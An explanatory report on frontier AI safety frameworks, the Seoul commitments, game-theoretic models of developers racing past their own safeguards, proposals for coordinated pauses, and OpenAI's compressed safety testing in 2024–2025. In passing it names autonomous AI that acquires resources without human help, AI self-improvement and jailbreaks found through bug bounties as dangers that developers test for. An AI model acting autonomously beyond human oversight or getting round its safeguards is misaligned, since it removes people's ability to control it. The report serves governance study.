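# Frontier AI safety frameworks and the pressure to release: what developers promised and what they did

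## What a safety framework promises

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models sets out how it will check them for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds any. The best known of the few companies that build such models are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind builds Gemini; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. Their models are general-purpose, so the same model that writes software and summarises contracts can also explain laboratory methods to a vaccine researcher, and may help somebody who wants a weapon.

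Frameworks deal with a narrow set of very bad outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most of them concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models. Unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less attention.

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that OpenAI credits with the original proposal. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By March 2025, twelve companies had a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

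No law required the early publishers to release a framework, though OpenAI presented its own as one way of meeting voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023. Part of the purpose was to help companies plan their own work. Good safeguards take time to build, and a company that starts on them only when a dangerous model is finished must either hold the model back or release it without them. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would forecast risks "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures".

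The documents were also meant for readers outside the company. OpenAI later wrote that it wanted accountability strong enough for the public, governments and other developers to trust it to follow its policy. Anthropic hoped other companies would draw on its policy when they wrote their own, and to some extent they did. Footnotes in OpenAI's 2025 revision acknowledge the influence of Anthropic's and Meta's policies. Lawmakers also drew on the frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. It is harder to establish how far the companies were trying to shape legislation in 2023, but a developer has an obvious interest in laws that resemble what it already does.

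### One if-then commitment, step by step

Most frameworks work mainly through if-then commitments, in which the developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place first. A good example is the commitment on biological weapons in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

OpenAI's safety framework starts from a threat, such as terrorists and other non-state groups using existing biological or chemical agents to carry out attacks more often. OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if it could cause "severe harm", defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The danger must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders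 from across OpenAI, approves the description of the threat.

OpenAI derives a capability threshold from the threat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, defines such thresholds as specific capabilities that may pose unacceptable risk unless effective measures reduce it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background), enabling them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the person could have had anyway, which OpenAI measures against the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were updated with every rival chatbot, each new model would appear to add little.

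OpenAI's staff then run automated tests on the model, with pass marks set in advance, covering the stages of making a biological weapon from the first idea to the weapon's release. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might find a way round refusals. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better techniques for drawing them out may appear later. If the automated results leave doubt, the advisory group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a trial by outside experts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the framework leaves out the details of OpenAI's capability tests.

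The results go into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a threshold has been crossed or more evidence is needed. OpenAI allows the group to use "holistic judgment" rather than rely on test scores alone. This is sensible given how crude the tests are, but it also gives the group a good deal of discretion. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed.

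If a model is rated High, OpenAI must have tighter security around it during development and protections against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. OpenAI might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor conversations for signs of weapons work, or restrict some abilities to customers whose identity it has checked. Staff describe the chosen measures, and the evidence that they work, in a Safeguards Report. The advisory group judges whether the measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase to which OpenAI attaches no number.

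In the final step, the advisory group recommends whether to release, and the chief executive or a designee decides and may accept any remaining risk. Executive leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group, which OpenAI notes has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can also delay a launch until the company has addressed the committee's concerns, according to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). Outside evaluators may take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available, but no step requires the agreement of anyone outside the company and its board.

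The "Critical" threshold is above High. A model would reach it if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out any safeguards for that level, and it promised to halt further development until it had specified them. In September 2026 OpenAI found that a model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

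Other developers follow a similar sequence under different names. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the chapter on weapons goes from the threat to an assessment against Google's "critical capability levels", then to outside testing and a conclusion. Anthropic's earlier policies had numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own protections, and xAI ties its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. METR found capability thresholds in nine companies' frameworks, but Cohere, Naver and Nvidia were not among the nine.

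### What companies promised in Seoul

Each company had set its own terms until 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies accepted a common set at an AI summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, along with firms from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

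The signatories also agreed on what the frameworks would contain. Each company would assess its models' risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it had chosen them, and describe how it would keep risks below them. In their strongest undertaking, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

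This is a serious promise, but much depends on the company that makes it. The company sets the threshold, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and judges whether the remaining risk falls below it. The signatories promised only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in outside scrutiny. They could withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalties, and the companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly.

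Companies had a mixed record on even the simplest commitment, publishing a framework by the deadline. Four more companies joined after Seoul, but METR's March 2025 list of published frameworks lacked six of the original sixteen signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

### Four strengths of statement

Statements in the same safety document can bind a company to very different degrees. The weakest kind only describes what the company does at the time of writing. For example, Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), "Today, we continually test our safeguards against AI misuse." It would be serious if this were false, but the statement doesn't commit Anthropic to continue the testing next year.

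A goal states what a developer aims to achieve without guaranteeing it. Anthropic, for example, planned to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, meaning ways of getting a model past its safeguards, that would match everything participants in its public bug bounty could find. "We have moderate confidence that we can achieve this goal," it wrote, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Missing that target would not have broken a promise. Anthropic reported finishing in October 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly described structured safety arguments about training runs as an "aspirational north star".

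Most if-then commitments are promises the company may revise. OpenAI's 2023 framework said, "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed", where "post-mitigation" means after safeguards are applied. The rule was unhedged, and a reader could check a release against it. But OpenAI also called the framework "a living document", and in April 2025 it removed the "medium" level and began to ask whether safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Until then, the rule bound OpenAI as any public promise does, through its reputation and through employees who could object.

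A company can release itself from a voluntary promise but not from a legally enforceable duty. California's SB 53, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, "sets transparency requirements on safety frameworks and incident reporting", and the state can seek penalties from a large developer that does not comply with its own published framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Readers therefore need both documents to distinguish what OpenAI must do from what it has said it will do.

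### Publishing, following and keeping a framework

People who argue over whether a developer "kept its word" are often arguing about different things. A company can publish a framework and not follow it, even if it leaves the text unchanged for years. It can follow its framework fully but rewrite it the week before a launch. It can also run careful tests under internal rules that it never publishes.

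A company breaks a rule when it acts against the version in force at the time. If it changes the rule first, the same act may comply. Critics can still object that the new rule is worse, or that the company wrote it to fit a product it already wanted to sell, but they need different evidence: the earlier version, the date of the change and the reasons the company gave.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of several of its own requirements in the first year of its policy. It had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was minor, but outsiders would have had little chance of spotting it themselves. In the same update, Anthropic lengthened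 the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

Developers routinely revise their frameworks. Anthropic's policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. Some updates clarified definitions, while version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own framework as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There are good reasons to revise, since the first versions relied on guesses about the abilities of models that did not yet exist. But under OpenAI's 2025 text, the person who can approve a release can also approve a change to the rule that would block it. In both cases, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a designee decides.

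Whether companies follow their frameworks is the hardest of these questions for outsiders to answer. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of compliance, which they say is because most frameworks are new, public information is scarce and standardised audits are lacking. They also cite a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

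## Why a developer may release ahead of its own rules

A developer that releases a model early gains customers and revenue immediately, while most of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on other people. This alone gives the developer an incentive to cut testing short. Competition strengthens this incentive, and so does the developer's power to write its own rules and judge whether they apply.

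### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies have each finished a model that, under their safety frameworks, needs two more months of work on safeguards. Each can wait or ship. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units, with Company A's listed first.

| | Company B waits | Company B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company A ships** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Company A does better by shipping, whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 4 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If B ships, A gets 2 by shipping and 1 by waiting. Game theorists say that shipping "dominates" waiting. B faces the same payoffs, so both companies ship and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had waited.

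In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

A penalty for shipping early can make waiting the better choice. Shipping raises a company's payoff by 1 whatever its rival does, so the expected penalty must exceed 1. But a company is penalized only if it is caught. If the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty must exceed 4, the company's entire payoff from shipping while its rival waits. The penalty might include lost customers or resignations as well as fines, but the fines are small. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts the maximum under California's SB 53 at $1 million per violation.

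The example has only one round, whereas real developers face each other again every few months. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a longer race, lasting nine rounds on average. Unsafe development earns a company more in every round and moves it forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but each unsafe choice adds to the risk that the company loses all its winnings at the end. Unsafe development can therefore be a mistake over the whole race even though it dominates in every round.

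### When the danger is shared

A disaster could also ruin the company that caused it, along with its rivals. Suppose each early release carries an expected loss of 0.8 for each of the two companies, because an accident might shut down the whole industry. A company still does better by releasing early, since it gains 1 and loses only 0.8. It has no commercial reason to count the 0.8 its rival loses, or any harm to the public. If the expected loss to each company rises above 1, both wait out of self-interest, and nobody has to detect or fine early releases.

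In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyze two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The only equilibrium is a race when the danger is low and restraint when it is high, while either can happen in between. The outcome therefore depends largely on how dangerous the companies believe their own models to be. A company that sincerely believes the risk is low will race even if its rival would have been willing to slow down.

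*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, models three competing labs that take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research. The more useful finding is that when one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full reduction in risk.

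### How much safety a racing team gives up

In the two-company game, a developer either waits or ships. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let teams choose how careful to be. Their model has four variables:

- n is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more and skimping on safety helps less.
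- s is the team's chosen level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its capability and s is its level of safety. Its AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

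Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and a disaster is now more likely in those cases, at an expected cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

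s = μ/(en)

or full safety if μ is at least en. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

With μ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, two teams take full precautions. Three teams choose a safety level of two-thirds, so the chance of disaster is 33%. With five teams, it is 60%. Halving the enmity among the five lowers it to 20%, because teams that care less about who wins have less reason to take risks.

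More information also makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the formulas give no risk when nobody knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows its own, and 42% when everybody knows everything. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. However, extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took more risks.

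This is awkward for safety frameworks, which encourage developers to publish what their models can do. But the teams in this model race only once and cannot respond to one another during the race. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can watch and respond to each other, and find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival reacts. Their version seems closer to the frontier industry, where companies release several models a year and study their rivals' models closely. A company that ships two months late usually gets another chance, so the pressure on any one release should be weaker than in a race with a single prize. That pressure should grow if companies start to believe that a decisive lead is near.

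### Promises made before the cost arrives

A company can want a strict rule when it writes one and regret it later, even if the danger and the competition are just what it expected. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) counts it as an advantage that companies can adopt such commitments without agreeing that major risks are imminent. This makes the commitments easier to adopt, but it also means that a company can sign one while thinking it may never have to act on it.

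Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that crosses a threshold until its safeguards are ready. It sees a 10% chance that the promise will ever cause a delay, which would cost $500 million, so the expected cost is $50 million. The goodwill of regulators and job applicants is worth $100 million, so the promise is worth making. Two years later, a model crosses the threshold. The delay will now cost $500 million for certain, and the company has already enjoyed much of the goodwill. Unless breaking the promise would do more than $500 million of damage, a profit-seeking company would now prefer a weaker rule, even if it made the promise sincerely.

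Economists call this time inconsistency. It is easy to confuse with learning, since in both cases a company decides that an old rule was too strict. The company's reasons can help tell them apart. It has learned something if new tests show that a danger is smaller than it feared, but if its reason is that rivals are moving quickly, it could have foreseen that problem when it made the promise.

### Judging one's own model

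The developer sets the threshold, runs the test, and interprets its own rules in unforeseen cases. At each step, an honest person can reach the convenient answer. Suppose a model is right at the threshold and a noisy test flags it half the time. If the team accepts the first reassuring result, but looks for faults in an alarming one and repeats the test up to twice, it will clear the model seven times out of eight. Each repeat may have had a sensible justification.

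Alaga and Schuett warned in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that developers could, intentionally or not, run tests in ways that kept their models below the danger threshold. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, cites Holden Karnofsky's account of strong pressure inside Anthropic to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky did not, however, think the company had made unreasonable calls.

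Developers can resist this bias. Some strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive tests, which a purely self-serving developer would not have done. Developers also know their models best, which Gallagher accepts was a reasonable argument for letting them lead.

Outside auditors would help more with the testing than with the threshold, because if a company has written an easy rule, an auditor will correctly report that it complied. Gallagher compares this with financial accounting in the United States, where an independent board, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the standards that public companies are audited against.

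### Investors, customers and suppliers of computing power

Even a developer with no close rival has commitments to meet. It has raised money on the expectation of future sales, promised products to customers, and arranged for computing power that it must pay for whether or not it has a model to train. Alaga and Schuett thought a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. They pass on advice to plan in advance which other projects could use the idle computers and to avoid promising release dates.

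Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made a stronger argument in July 2024. They argued that training a frontier model costs so much that only large technology companies and very large investors can fund it, and that these backers won't put billions into a model its developer may decline to sell. A developer that puts safety first must therefore, in their view, behave like any other profit-maximising company, or its backers will take their money and chips to one that does. They concluded that Responsible Scaling Policies, by which they meant safety frameworks in general, "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

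In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Within days, the board agreed to reinstate him.

That episode shows that a company's formal structure can be weaker than it looks, but Hermle and Leicht's conclusion goes too far. Investors put billions into OpenAI while it capped their returns, and into Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a legal purpose beyond profit. They also have reason to fear an accident that would destroy their investment. The argument is most convincing for long, open-ended pauses. It is much less convincing for a delay of a few weeks, because few investors would abandon a leading developer over that.

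According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very difficult to restrain. The sums involved have grown since 2024. Quartz reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026. The company filed confidentially to go public the following month. In the same week, it published an essay saying that the world should have the option to pause frontier development, but it did not offer to pause alone.

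### Why a developer might hold back

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety through a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it. The main example is recruitment. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a good practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei acknowledges a tension, because the effect is stronger when the careful company is in the lead, but being in the lead also speeds up the field.

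The mechanism is plausible, although most of the evidence comes from the recollection of someone with a stake in it. It also depends on what applicants and customers can see, and although they can compare published frameworks fairly easily, they can't tell whether a team repeated an awkward test. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects instead that the industry shouldn't police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that is winning.

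Customers reward some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing firms that buy the same AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The AI provider may spend too little, because the firms don't pay it for the full benefit. However, Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the ones that frameworks are meant to address. A travel agency will notice if its chatbot is rude, but it has no similar way to notice if the same model gives slightly too much help to a terrorist.

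Public criticism can act as the penalty in the two-company game if people notice the breach and care about it. The record isn't encouraging. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking every lab to pause large training runs for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

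Lawsuits might be a stronger deterrent. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that voluntary commitments can grow into industry best practice, which courts may then use to decide whether a company was negligent. A developer that ignored its own framework would find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident. That risk may also encourage its lawyers to make the next framework vaguer. Damages are a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it has.

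The hardest defence to assess is that a careful company makes the world less safe by falling behind. In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The argument has some merit, and Gan's finding about a lone lab's restraint supports it. But, as Felstead observes, every lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors, which would give every lab the same reason to continue.

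The risk that a rival catches up also depends on how long the delay is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped advancing. That risk is a serious objection to a two-year pause but a poor one to three more weeks of testing. Domestic competitors may be closer, but a developer that cites them should be able to say which one would overtake it and when.

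### What each explanation predicts

| If this has the most influence | Release decisions should look like this |
|---|---|
| Rivalry | Developers shorten tests or relax rules around a competitor's launch, and hold back more readily when they have a clear lead. |
| Inconsistency over time | Rules stay strict while thresholds are distant and loosen as a model approaches them, even without a new rival. |
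| Self-assessment | The text may not change, but doubtful results and unclear wording usually favour release. Outside testers are stricter. |
| Investors, customers and computing costs | Developers prefer short delays, or restricted access for paying customers, to open-ended pauses. |
| Race to the top and reputation | Developers keep the promises that outsiders can check, and competitors copy them. |
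| Liability | Safeguards are strongest against harms that a court could trace to the model, and promises become vaguer. |
| Keeping a careful company in front | The developer releases only what it needs to keep its lead, and supports rules that would bind it as well as its rivals. |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same release. A developer that relaxes a rule just after a competitor's launch may be protecting its sales, or it may sincerely believe that the competitor is dangerous. Knowing what the developer gave up helps in judging its motives. A delay is little evidence of caution if the product wasn't ready, and a restricted release is weaker evidence if the chosen customers pay well. Commercial motives don't easily explain a company's decision to hold back a finished model while a rival takes its customers.

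### Pausing together

If no developer wants to delay a release alone, the obvious answer is for them to coordinate. Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it and pauses work on similar models. Other developers are told of the result and do the same. The developer then works out what went wrong and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help. Work resumes only once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

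They describe four versions:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers sign a contract with one another, with financial penalties for breaking it.
- Each developer hires the same auditor, which tests all their models and tells everyone when to stop.
- The law requires the tests and the pause, and a regulator enforces both.

Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising as a compromise between what would work well and what companies might accept. It addresses two of the problems above, since the company no longer judges its own model and its rivals have to stop as well. But it gives one auditor a great deal of power, which developers may not accept.

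American competition law is another obstacle. Courts ordinarily treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose, and a contract to pause looks very much like one. Felstead considers separate contracts with a shared auditor easier to defend, though still risky. Purely voluntary pauses raise little legal concern because they involve no agreement, but they are unreliable for the same reason. Arguing that a pause protects the public might not help, since the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence of engineers' ban on competitive bidding. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require the pause, because developers that pause to obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

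Companies would also have to know that their rivals had stopped. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", according to Quartz. Cheating becomes more tempting the longer a pause lasts, because a follower could catch up sooner. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower that needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a mutual pause needs fewer than six after two years of full compliance.

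Not everyone accepts that a pause is needed. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the group's own research disputing that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI. Amodei doesn't want a complete halt either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the access of an employee, then coordinate limits on the speed of progress among democratic countries, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He said some of the coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for others.

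On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, it does not slow the race because each lab still gains as much by going faster. Audits make a breach more likely to be noticed, but in the two-company game, better detection changes the decision only if a large enough penalty follows. The accord leaves any penalty to customers, employees and the public.

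## OpenAI shortens testing and adds a competitor clause, 2024 to 2025

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that works with text, speech and images. This was the company's first big chance to apply its five-month-old Preparedness Framework, and staff had one week to run the tests.

### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI had a rule against releasing any model that scored above "medium" with safeguards in place. To apply it, the company had promised to rate its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, meaning the ability to act and acquire resources without much human help. Staff would run the same tests on versions with and without safeguards, including versions trained for the misuse being tested. They would test before, during and after training, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model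 more than doubled.

Independent auditors would check the tests, but the Safety Advisory Group could decide how often. OpenAI set no minimum number of days for running the tests or reading the results.

### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported on the launch, citing three people familiar with the matter who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and invited staff to a launch party before the safety tests began. Some of the safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the date, and testers squeezed the work into one week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said.

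OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but accepted that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking how it worked.

The team had prepared for that week. In April it agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the tests and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

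The fallback was a real precaution, because a bad result could have led OpenAI to release a different model. It also meant that OpenAI could respond to a bad result without delaying the launch. The fallback would have helped only if a week was long enough to notice the problem.

The single week covered the tests for catastrophic risks under the Preparedness Framework. Some other testing lasted much longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers tried successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, starting about two months before the launch and finishing more than a month after it. In a safety update that year, OpenAI wrote that it had used outside experts' findings on early versions to build its own tests.

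This record doesn't show that OpenAI broke its framework. OpenAI hadn't promised a longer test period, and the preparedness representative denied that the week was too short for the tests it had promised. The employee who said the process had failed did not cite a particular rule. The episode is much better evidence of pressure, since even the team that defended the tests said it didn't want to repeat the experience.

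Former employees made similar complaints. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o launched and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described rushed safety work done to meet a shipping date, so the problem probably began before GPT-4o.

### From months to days

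Held told the Post that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time for testing in future, but nine months later the Financial Times reported that it was allowing less. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes the eight as OpenAI staff or third-party testers. Many outlets, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), repeated the Financial Times story without independently confirming it.

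Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that testers had up to six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, while some testers of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, were expected to get less than a week. One person said some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities emerged only two months into the tests. A person who knew the o3 tests said OpenAI had been more thorough when the technology mattered less, and called the haste "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some researchers also thought the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

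OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and tested versions close to the final model. This could explain much of the reduction in testing time. Automated tests can do in hours what might take a team of experts weeks, and a model that differs little from its predecessor needs less new testing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says the company could now improve models often, sometimes without a major new training run.

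But o3 was not a small update, since the framework OpenAI published that same month used the step from o1 to o3 as its example of a "generational model improvement". Automated tests are also best at finding dangers that somebody has already thought of. If it really took two months to find some of GPT-4's abilities, a week may be too short to find the unexpected abilities of a more capable model.

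The eight sources, who include people from outside the company, are stronger evidence than the three behind the GPT-4o story, though people who are unhappy with a process are more likely to talk to a reporter about it. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing how long each round of tests lasted. If the eight are right, the company did not keep the promise of more time that Held described, but it had never written that promise into its framework.

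The new version, which OpenAI published four days after the Financial Times story, did not include one either. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted its provisions by how strongly they bind the company, from "allows" to "demands". They found that OpenAI did not guarantee the time, resources or independence that its tests would need. They also concluded that the framework demands no evaluations at all, but they applied a very strict standard. Part of their reasoning is that the framework is only a PDF, which is true of every voluntary policy. Their finding about time, however, is one that anyone can check against the text.

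### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

On 14 April 2025, a day before it published the new framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The company said this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

Under the new framework, OpenAI promises to test "every frontier model" that it plans to release. It gives o1 and o3 as examples but doesn't define the term. The framework covers incremental updates only if they are unexpectedly more capable, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI also promised to publish its findings with each frontier release, but it can release a model that it places below the frontier without publishing any results. Outsiders then have difficulty checking that classification, because they would need the kind of evidence that a system card contains.

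The older framework was still in force when OpenAI released GPT-4.1. Its "medium" limit applied to every model, including those not at the frontier, so OpenAI still needed grounds to believe that GPT-4.1 was within the limit. In the framework, OpenAI promised to show its reports and decisions to the board and staff, but it mentioned system cards only as something it already produced. Releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card was therefore more clearly a departure from practice than a breach of a rule.

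OpenAI had been fairly generous about publishing its findings. Its April announcement listed earlier releases for which it had done so, including o3-mini (a smaller model) and Operator (an agent that uses a web browser). The company may well have been right that GPT-4.1 added little danger. A full system card for every minor model would be wasteful, but a page of test scores would have taken little work and let readers judge for themselves.

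### What changed in April 2025

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Levels** | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical |
| **Tracked areas** | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| **Testing** | The same tests with and without safeguards | Automated tests for every covered model, and closer study if the advisory group wants it |
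| **Outside checks** | Independent audits, at intervals set by the advisory group | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and testers are available |
| **Emergency drills** | Recommended at least yearly | No longer a priority |
| **Rivals' conduct** | No provision | Competitor clause |

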